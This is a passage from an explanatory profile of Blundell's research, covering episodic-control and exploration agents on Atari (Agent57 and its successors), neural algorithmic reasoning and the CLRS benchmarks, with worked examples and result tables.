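Here $r_1$ is the reward for the action just taken, $r_2$ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is 0.99. With $N = 100$, which is about seven seconds of play, the estimate at the end is multiplied by about 0.37. A single reward can affect the stored values of the hundred actions before it without passing back one action at a time.

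If the key is new, the agent adds an entry. If the same key is already there, the agent moves the old value toward the new one:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i+\alpha\,\big(Q^{(N)}-Q_i\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a stored value of 10 and a new estimate of 6 give 8, whereas the 2016 rule would have kept the 10. When a memory is full, the agent overwrites the entry that has gone longest without appearing as a neighbor.

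The stored values can change at once, but the network that produces the keys learns more slowly by design, from small batches of recent experience. If the keys also changed quickly, the agent would no longer find its old entries.

The table gives median scores over 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. Prioritized Replay is a version of DQN that trains more often on its most informative experiences.

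| Frames | Hours of play | DQN | Prioritized Replay | Model-Free Episodic Control | Neural Episodic Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 19 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 46 | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 93 | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 185 | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

After five hours, DQN was still no better than random play. Prioritized Replay overtook Neural Episodic Control only between 20 and 40 million frames. The memory agents did worse on mean scores, which a few very high-scoring games can dominate. Three methods had higher means than Neural Episodic Control by 20 million frames, and at 40 million even DQN was slightly ahead, at 151% against 145%.

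Pritzel and colleagues said their agent needed a tenth of the experience that earlier data-efficient agents did. The claim roughly holds for the first few million frames. The agent reached 27.8% after 2 million frames, a score Prioritized Replay passed somewhere between 10 and 20 million. By 20 million frames, it was still more data-efficient, but by less than a factor of two.

Some of Neural Episodic Control's gain over DQN and A3C came from its use of unclipped rewards rather than its memory. DQN and A3C clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, which removes the difference between large and small rewards. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, they collected small rewards and rarely sought the special items that make the enemies vulnerable. Neural Episodic Control used the real scores and pursued the enemies. But it also learned much faster on *Pong* and *Boxing*, where no reward exceeds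 1, so unclipped rewards cannot explain all of the gain.

*Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) criticizes both agents for generalizing poorly from their tables and proposes combining episodic memory with DQN. Memory also doesn't help an agent that has never found a reward. Neural Episodic Control scored 42 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0 on *Pitfall!*, compared with human scores of about 4,800 and 6,500.

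### Exploring with a random network

Most agents of the time explored by occasionally taking a random action, which rarely leads anywhere new. If a reward lies 20 correct left-or-right choices away, random choices reach it about once in a million attempts. An agent needs to pursue one unfamiliar plan for many steps instead.

Bootstrapped DQN does this by giving the network ten outputs, called heads, that each make their own estimate of every action's value. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows it to the end. This is Thompson sampling, as in the mushroom experiment, but with one draw per episode. On a test task with a long chain of states, a version that used the same network but picked a new head at every step failed. On 49 Atari games, Osband and colleagues found that Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than DQN, though final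 scores were similar. The agent found the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* after 20 million frames but didn't properly learn from it.

The name comes from the bootstrap, a statistical technique that gives each head a different random sample of the data. In the Atari experiments all ten heads trained on the same data, because sampling made little difference to the results. The heads differed mainly in their random starting weights, as the networks in a deep ensemble do.

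Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, added random noise to the network's weights. Each noisy weight has a mean and a spread, as in Bayes by Backprop, but there is no prior, and the result need not approximate a posterior. Training adjusts the amount of noise along with the other parameters. Adding noise raised DQN's median score on 57 games from 83% to 123%. The researchers cautioned that the noise may have helped training as well as exploration. One reason to suspect this is that their DQN agent drew new noise before every action, so it did not stick to one plan as Bootstrapped DQN does.

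### Rewards for novelty

Neither method solved the hardest games. *Never Give Up*, by Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), takes a more direct approach by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Earlier bonuses of this kind faded as the agent got used to a place, leaving it no reason to go back even if the place led somewhere new. The new agent combines a bonus that resets every episode with another that fades over all of training.

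To compute the first bonus, the agent starts each episode with an empty memory and stores every situation it meets. The bonus is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has already been in a similar situation during the episode. Screens seldom repeat exactly, so the agent estimates $n$ from the distances to the nearest stored situations, using an inverse-distance formula much like the one in Neural Episodic Control. Unlike the memory in Neural Episodic Control, this one records only the situations the agent has visited, not the rewards that followed.

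The lifetime part relies on a second network that learns to predict the output of a fixed, random one. It predicts well for screens it has often seen and badly for new ones, so its error measures novelty. The agent converts the error to a number $\alpha_t$, which is 1 when the error is average, and multiplies the two parts:

$$r_t^{\text{novelty}} = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

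If the agent has been in a similar situation four times this episode, its episodic bonus is 0.5. When $\alpha_t$ is 3, the total is 1.5. After long training, $\alpha_t$ may drop to 1 or below, which brings the total down to 0.5. The formula never multiplies by less than 1, so the total can't fall below the episodic bonus, and this keeps the agent exploring.

An agent that looks for novelty can get stuck on things that change by themselves, much as someone standing on a busy street corner sees new faces all day without exploring anything. Badia and colleagues therefore trained the network that describes situations to identify, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took. Details that the agent cannot affect don't help with this task, so the network's descriptions tend to leave them out. In a maze whose walls changed color at every step, this agent learned to explore systematically,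 while one with an untrained description network moved back and forth.

The novelty bonus is not part of the game's score, and pursuing it can lower the score. So one network learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, that give the bonus different weights, from zero to 0.3. Only the zero-weight policy counts in the results. On *Pitfall!* the agent averaged 8,400 points, and no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-made features. It crossed 14 rooms before its first reward. After 35 billion frames on each of 57 games, it beat the human score on 51. R2D2, the DeepMind agent on which it was based, had beaten the human score on 52, so better exploration had made the agent worse at other games.

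### Agent57 and its faster successor

Never Give Up spent equal time on all 32 policies, whichever game it was playing. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) let the agent choose among its policies. Each policy combines a weight on novelty with a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999. A reward 1,000 actions away counts for almost nothing at 0.99 but for about 90% of its value at 0.9999. The higher factor matters in *Skiing*, where the only reward comes at the end of the run.

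Before each episode, a controller picks a policy. It favors those with the best game scores over the last 160 episodes, but tries others often enough to detect whether they have improved. In some games it began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that play only for points. In *Skiing* it soon settled on a high discount factor.

Agent57 also uses separate networks to predict game rewards and novelty bonuses. In *Surround*, scoring a point ends the round, while wandering brings more novelty. Never Give Up used a single network, which mixed up the two predictions so badly that the agent played no better than at random. With separate networks, its score was nearly perfect.

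Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It did so on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but *Skiing* took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead, had higher mean and median scores, but it beat the benchmark on only 51 games and learned nothing on some of the others. The controller accounts for a good part of Agent57's improvement. Adding it to a version of R2D2 with no novelty bonus raised the number of games above the benchmark from 52 to 54.

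*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that passed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. The 200-fold figure in the title compares the number of frames that this agent and its predecessor, Agent57, each needed on their slowest game. For individual games, the reduction averaged 63-fold and ranged from 9-fold on *Road Runner* to 721-fold on *Skiing*.

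The largest gain came from changing how the agent updates its values. Agent57 used an old copy of its network to calculate what each value should be, which is stable but slow. The new agent uses the current network and ignores any update that would push a value further from the old copy once the two differ by too much. It also trains all 32 policies on every piece of experience, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it. After a billion frames, the new agent matched Agent57 on the number of games, but its median score was 1,185%, well below Agent57's 1,933%.

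Seventy-five days is still far more than the two hours a person needs. Other researchers limit training to 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play, and test on 26 games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports an agent that beat the human score on 12 of them. Kapturowski and colleagues objected that such a low limit steers research toward games where exploration is easy.

### How general is an Atari agent?

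Badia and colleagues described Agent57 as the most general Atari agent. They argued that the games are varied and that independent companies designed them to challenge people, so researchers could not tailor the games to their agents. Counting the games an agent plays well, instead of averaging its scores, also shows whether it excels at some and fails at others.

The word "general" here describes the learning method. Kapturowski and colleagues noted that their agent trains separately on each game, producing 57 networks that each play one game. They tuned the method's settings on eight of the 57 games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Skiing*, so some of the hardest tests had already been used to develop it. They listed 3D navigation and more complex actions among the things still to try.

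Human level is also harder to reach in some games than in others. In *Skiing*, the human score is about 92% of the way from random play to a perfect run, while in *Beam Rider*, MuZero scored more than 270 times the human level. Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark may understate what people can do, and that all current agents were far from perfect on some games.

The agents may also have memorized games that always run the same way. This is a fair worry about episodic control because there were exact repeats in the 2016 experiments. It is less of a worry for the 2022 agent, which did about as well when the games sometimes repeated its previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose.

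People also come to a new game already knowing what keys, ladders and enemies are, while these agents start from nothing. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) starts from the premise that human memories include prior knowledge and meaning, which earlier episodic agents lacked, and uses a large language model to add them. Agent57's record is good evidence that one method can learn many different games given enough practice, but weak evidence about how an agent would cope with a task it had not practiced.

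## Algorithmic reasoning, recent work and present role

In 2019 Blundell also began publishing on neural networks that learn known procedures, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route on a map. The Atari agents, by contrast, had learned each game from scratch. Blundell's main collaborator on the new work was Petar Veličković, a colleague at DeepMind, and the two called the field neural algorithmic reasoning.

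### Why a network should imitate an algorithm

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković and Blundell (2021) started from what algorithms do better than neural networks. A correct sorting program will sort a list of integers of any length. Neural networks offer no such guarantee, even for lists of a length they were trained on. But they can work with messy data, which algorithms cannot.

Their example was a 1955 study of railways by T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross. To find where a rail network would clog, Harris and Ross treated junctions as points and tracks as links, and gave each link a single number for its capacity. An algorithm can solve that problem exactly, but they admitted that estimating the capacities was "to a considerable extent, an art". If the estimates are bad, the algorithm's exact solution is for a network that differs from the real one.

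One remedy is to train a network to estimate the capacities from raw data and pass them to the algorithm. Veličković and Blundell thought this left the real difficulty in place. Everything the network has learned about a stretch of track still has to fit into one number, and the algorithm treats that number as free of error. They proposed replacing the algorithm as well, with a network that carries out the same steps on long lists of numbers. Their plan has three stages:

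1. Train a network on artificial examples to copy the algorithm. An encoder turns the clean inputs into lists of numbers, a processor carries out the steps, and a decoder turns the result into an answer.
2. Build a new encoder and decoder for the real problem. The encoder might read live traffic data, for example, and the decoder might produce the fastest route.
3. Attach them to the old processor and train them on real examples, keeping the processor's weights fixed.

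The fixed processor should preserve the algorithm while the new encoder learns what input to give it. The main evidence in 2021 was XLVIN, a reinforcement learning agent that applied this design to value iteration, a planning method that normally needs full knowledge of the environment. XLVIN learned from less data than more traditional agents.

Veličković and Blundell also discussed training a network to call existing algorithms as tools. They said this works well when a known algorithm fits the problem, so the reason to train a network to imitate algorithms instead is to handle problems that no known algorithm quite fits.

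### One shortest-path update

The processor came from earlier work. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, with Blundell as last author, trained networks to copy the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths in a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node stores the length of the best route found so far from a source. At every step, each node checks whether going through a neighbor would be shorter:

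$$x_i \leftarrow \min\Big(x_i,\ \min_{j}\,(x_j + e_{ji})\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the distance stored at node $i$, and $e_{ji}$ is the length of the edge from its neighbor $j$. The example graph has a source S and three other nodes, A, B and C, with edges S–A of length 0.9, S–B of 0.2, A–B of 0.4 and A–C of 0.5. The table gives each node's distance and, in brackets, its predecessor, the node before it on the best route.

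| Node | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | ∞ | 0.9 (S) | 0.6 (B) | 0.6 (B) |
| B | ∞ | 0.2 (S) | 0.2 (S) | 0.2 (S) |
| C | ∞ | ∞ | 1.4 (A) | 1.1 (A) |

In step 2, A's route through B, with a length of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, replaces the direct edge. C's distance is updated in the same step, but from A's old distance of 0.9, so it takes a third step to fall from 1.4 to 1.1.

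The network's update has the same shape:

$$h_i = U\Big(z_i,\ \max_{j}\, M(z_i, z_j, e_{ji})\Big)$$

Each node now holds a list of 32 numbers, $z_i$, instead of one distance. The function $M$ computes a message along each edge, the maximum keeps the largest value in each position, and $U$ combines the result with $z_i$ to produce a new list, $h_i$. A decoder then computes a distance and a predecessor from $h_i$. Training sets the weights in $M$ and $U$.

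A maximum can replace a minimum if the signs are reversed. In step 2, A could receive −0.9 from S and −0.6 from B. C has no route yet, so its distance would normally be infinite. Because a network can't handle infinity, the researchers used the longest shortest path plus one instead, here 2.1. C's message would then be −2.6. The maximum is −0.6, the negative of the correct distance, 0.6. Averaging the three messages would give about −1.37, which matches no route and would change whenever A gained a neighbor.

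During training, the researchers compared the network's distances and predecessors with the algorithm's after every step. The network also learned breadth-first search, which finds the nodes reachable from the source. All the training graphs had 20 nodes. The table gives the share of correct predecessors at the final step.

| Nodes in the test graph | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
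| Correct predecessors | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% | 67.7% |

Accuracy depended on the design choices. At 100 nodes, a network that averaged its messages got only 43.9% right. A network that took the maximum instead got 78.8% when trained only on final answers, and 81.1% when trained without breadth-first search.

These percentages are per node, and a route is right only if every predecessor along it is right. If errors were independent, 88.8% accuracy per node would make about 30% of ten-step routes correct, and 67.7% would make about 2% correct. Training on larger graphs helped considerably. After training on 100-node graphs, the network got 96.3% of predecessors right on 1,000-node graphs.

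### The CLRS benchmark

Researchers in this area mostly made their own test data, so their results were hard to compare. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provided a common test called CLRS-30, named after the initials of the four people who wrote a standard algorithms textbook. Blundell was again last author. Puigdomènech Badia had earlier led the work on Agent57.

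The team surveyed 94 algorithms and data structures from the textbook and kept 30 algorithms, for tasks such as sorting, searching, matching strings and finding shortest paths. They excluded problems with no known efficient solution, tasks with numerical answers and algorithms that need extra memory, such as merge sort.

The benchmark represents every task as a graph. To sort a list, the network treats each item as a node and points from it to the item that should come before it. The benchmark also supplies the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, insertion sort passes through 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and ends with the sorted list. All correct sorting algorithms give the same answer, so the network can learn which one to copy only from the hints.

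Networks train on 1,000 examples per algorithm, each with 16 nodes, and are tested on examples with 64. A message-passing network like the one from 2019 scored above 90% on nearly all tasks at 16 nodes but averaged 45.0% at 64. The best of the five networks averaged 50.8% at 64 nodes, but only 15.5% on sorting and 2.0% on strings. The team called the benchmark "far from solved for most tasks".

Blundell and Veličković later co-wrote two follow-up papers on algorithmic reasoning, according to the reference list of *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023). *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* improved on the first results and trained one processor on all the algorithms. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* trained networks to predict the same next step when a change to the input would not affect what the algorithm does.

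CLRS-Text turns the same thirty tasks into text for language models. In *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark*, Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues (2024), including Blundell and Veličković, trained Google's small Gemma 2B model on all thirty. Given a list, the model writes out the intermediate states and then the answer. The researchers plotted accuracy for each algorithm and gave no overall score. They concluded that language models "barely extrapolate at all" beyond the sizes they were trained on. Changing how the model represents positions in the text helped, but the benefit soon faded on longer inputs.

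They contrasted this with graph networks, which handle inputs four times larger. The comparison is rough, because a text answer counts only if every character matches, while the graph benchmark gives credit for each correct part. If errors were independent, a model that placed each of 64 items correctly 97% of the time would get a whole list right only about 14% of the time. The researchers also switched off code tools, because a model that can run code can simply run the algorithm. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which saw two examples of each task but had no special training, did worse than Gemma. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

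### Do learned procedures break on larger inputs?

The main objection to this work is that a network may match an algorithm on small inputs without having learned it. CLRS-30 only partly tests for this. In *SALSA-CLRS*, Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) pointed out that CLRS-30 connects every node to every other, which takes too much memory and time on large graphs. Their version uses only the edges an algorithm needs.

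In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) used that version to show that perfect training results can mislead. They trained 23 copies of a network on breadth-first search, each from a different random start. Six of them reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on large graphs that were deep and densely connected. One was exact for 15 steps, began marking nodes as reached too early at step 16, and had marked the entire graph by step 17.

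Almost all training graphs were at most five steps deep, so the hints did not penalize a network for errors at later steps. The six networks failed because they used each node's number of neighbors as an input, and the dense graphs pushed that number beyond its usual range. Removing the input, or adding 200 dense graphs to the training data, fixed every failure in that network. But the remedy is not general, because one of the benchmark's own models, which has no such input, went wrong from step 18 on a released set of 1,600-node graphs.

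Veličković and Blundell acknowledged in 2021 that neural networks offer no guarantees. Markeeva and colleagues addressed this more fully. They defined reasoning as "a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem" and did not require it to be fully accurate, since people also reason approximately. They added that a model given a very unusual input should at least report low confidence or decline to answer. Blundell's deep ensembles were meant to make this possible.

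This answers a critic who demands perfection, but a network that suddenly marks a whole graph as reached is not robust either. The argument from 1955 is stronger because an exact algorithm's guarantee covers only clean inputs. When someone has to estimate the inputs from messy data, both methods are imperfect and the network may do better. There is no reason to prefer the network for sorting a list of integers. CLRS-30 uses only clean inputs, so it can test whether a network has learned an algorithm but not whether learning it was worthwhile.

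### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores on CLRS-30 have risen a great deal since 2022. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) gave the network a list of numbers for each pair of nodes instead of one for each node. To update the list for the pair (A, C), the network considers every third node B and combines the lists for (A, B) and (B, C), much as a classical all-pairs shortest-path algorithm does. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) kept this design but changed how the network chooses among the third nodes.

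FloydNet, like most current networks, blends its candidates using attention, which gives higher-scoring ones more weight. Adding candidates dilutes the weight on the best one. If the right candidate scores 5 points above all the others in the usual softmax formula, it gets 91% of the weight among 16 candidates, 70% among 64 and 13% among 1,000. Mohsenvand's "cold" attention avoids this dilution by keeping only the best candidate and the number of ties. The general version, which produced the two scores in the table below, uses cold attention in half its channels.

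| Network | Average on CLRS-30 | Hints during training |
|---|---|---|
| Best network in the original CLRS-30 paper | 50.84% | Yes |
| FloydNet | 96.64% | On 10 of the 30 tasks |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task | 97.04% | No |
| Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks | 97.20% | No |

The half-point difference among the last three rows matters less than the absence of hints. Without hints on any task, FloydNet scored 2.2 points below Mohsenvand's separate networks. A fully cold version got every test input right on 9 of the 12 tasks that depend only on comparing numbers. Using it on those 12 tasks and the general version on the other 18 raised the average to 97.98%, though Mohsenvand made some of these choices after seeing results. Cold attention found the largest item at least 99.95% of the time in sets a thousand times larger than any in training. Errors remain on string matching and a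 few other tasks.

Both designs require a lot of computation because the work at each step grows with the cube of the number of nodes. A 64-node graph has about 262,000 combinations to check, and a 1,600-node graph has about 4.1 billion.

Other researchers have aimed for exactness directly. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) restricts each node to a fixed set of states, which stops small errors from building up. According to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), the method is perfect on larger inputs for several graph algorithms. But it relies on hints, and Mohsenvand notes that without them it labels only 79% of nodes correctly when running breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

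In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues proved that graph networks can, with high probability, learn Bellman–Ford and many other algorithms exactly. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, numbers of limited precision and a cap on the number of neighbors each node has. The networks train on the algorithm's individual instructions, which someone must write out first. It remains harder to guarantee that a network will learn an unknown procedure from examples.

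Mohsenvand also tested the other half of the 2021 plan, joining a reasoner to a part that reads raw data. A language model with 7 billion parameters and fixed weights read the text, and the cold layer learned to chain the facts it read. After training on at most 16 statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", the combined system answered every question about ancestors correctly with 1,000 statements, while the language model alone fell to 44%. On family stories written by people, the cold layer raised the score only from 33.3% to 64.6%, below the 73.2% of the best frontier reasoning model. The layer made almost no mistakes when Mohsenvand supplied the family relations directly, so most of the remaining errors come from reading the stories.

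### Mathematics, images and text

Blundell's publication list also includes *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (*Nature*, 2021). DeepMind researchers and mathematicians trained networks to predict one property of a mathematical object from its other properties. If the predictions were good, they checked which properties mattered most, and the mathematicians used this information to form conjectures and try to prove them. One result was a theorem linking algebraic and geometric properties of knots.

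Two papers from 2024 are about models that handle both images and text. *Synth2* uses artificial captions and image embeddings (numerical representations of images) as extra training data. *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* introduced SPARC, which matches individual words to parts of a picture, whereas earlier methods matched a whole caption to a whole picture. A third 2024 paper returned to exploration driven by novelty.

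### Present role and public statements

Teh's group page at the University of Oxford is still the best available source for Blundell's job as research director, but it doesn't include his team or projects. The page is fairly current, since it lists a researcher due to arrive in October 2026, though Blundell's entry is under former members and may be older.

Google DeepMind changed leaders in 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Blundell's co-authors on Bayes by Backprop, would run it. Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The announcement does not mention Blundell.

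General searches for Blundell's name turned up no interviews or talks about AI safety, risk or governance.
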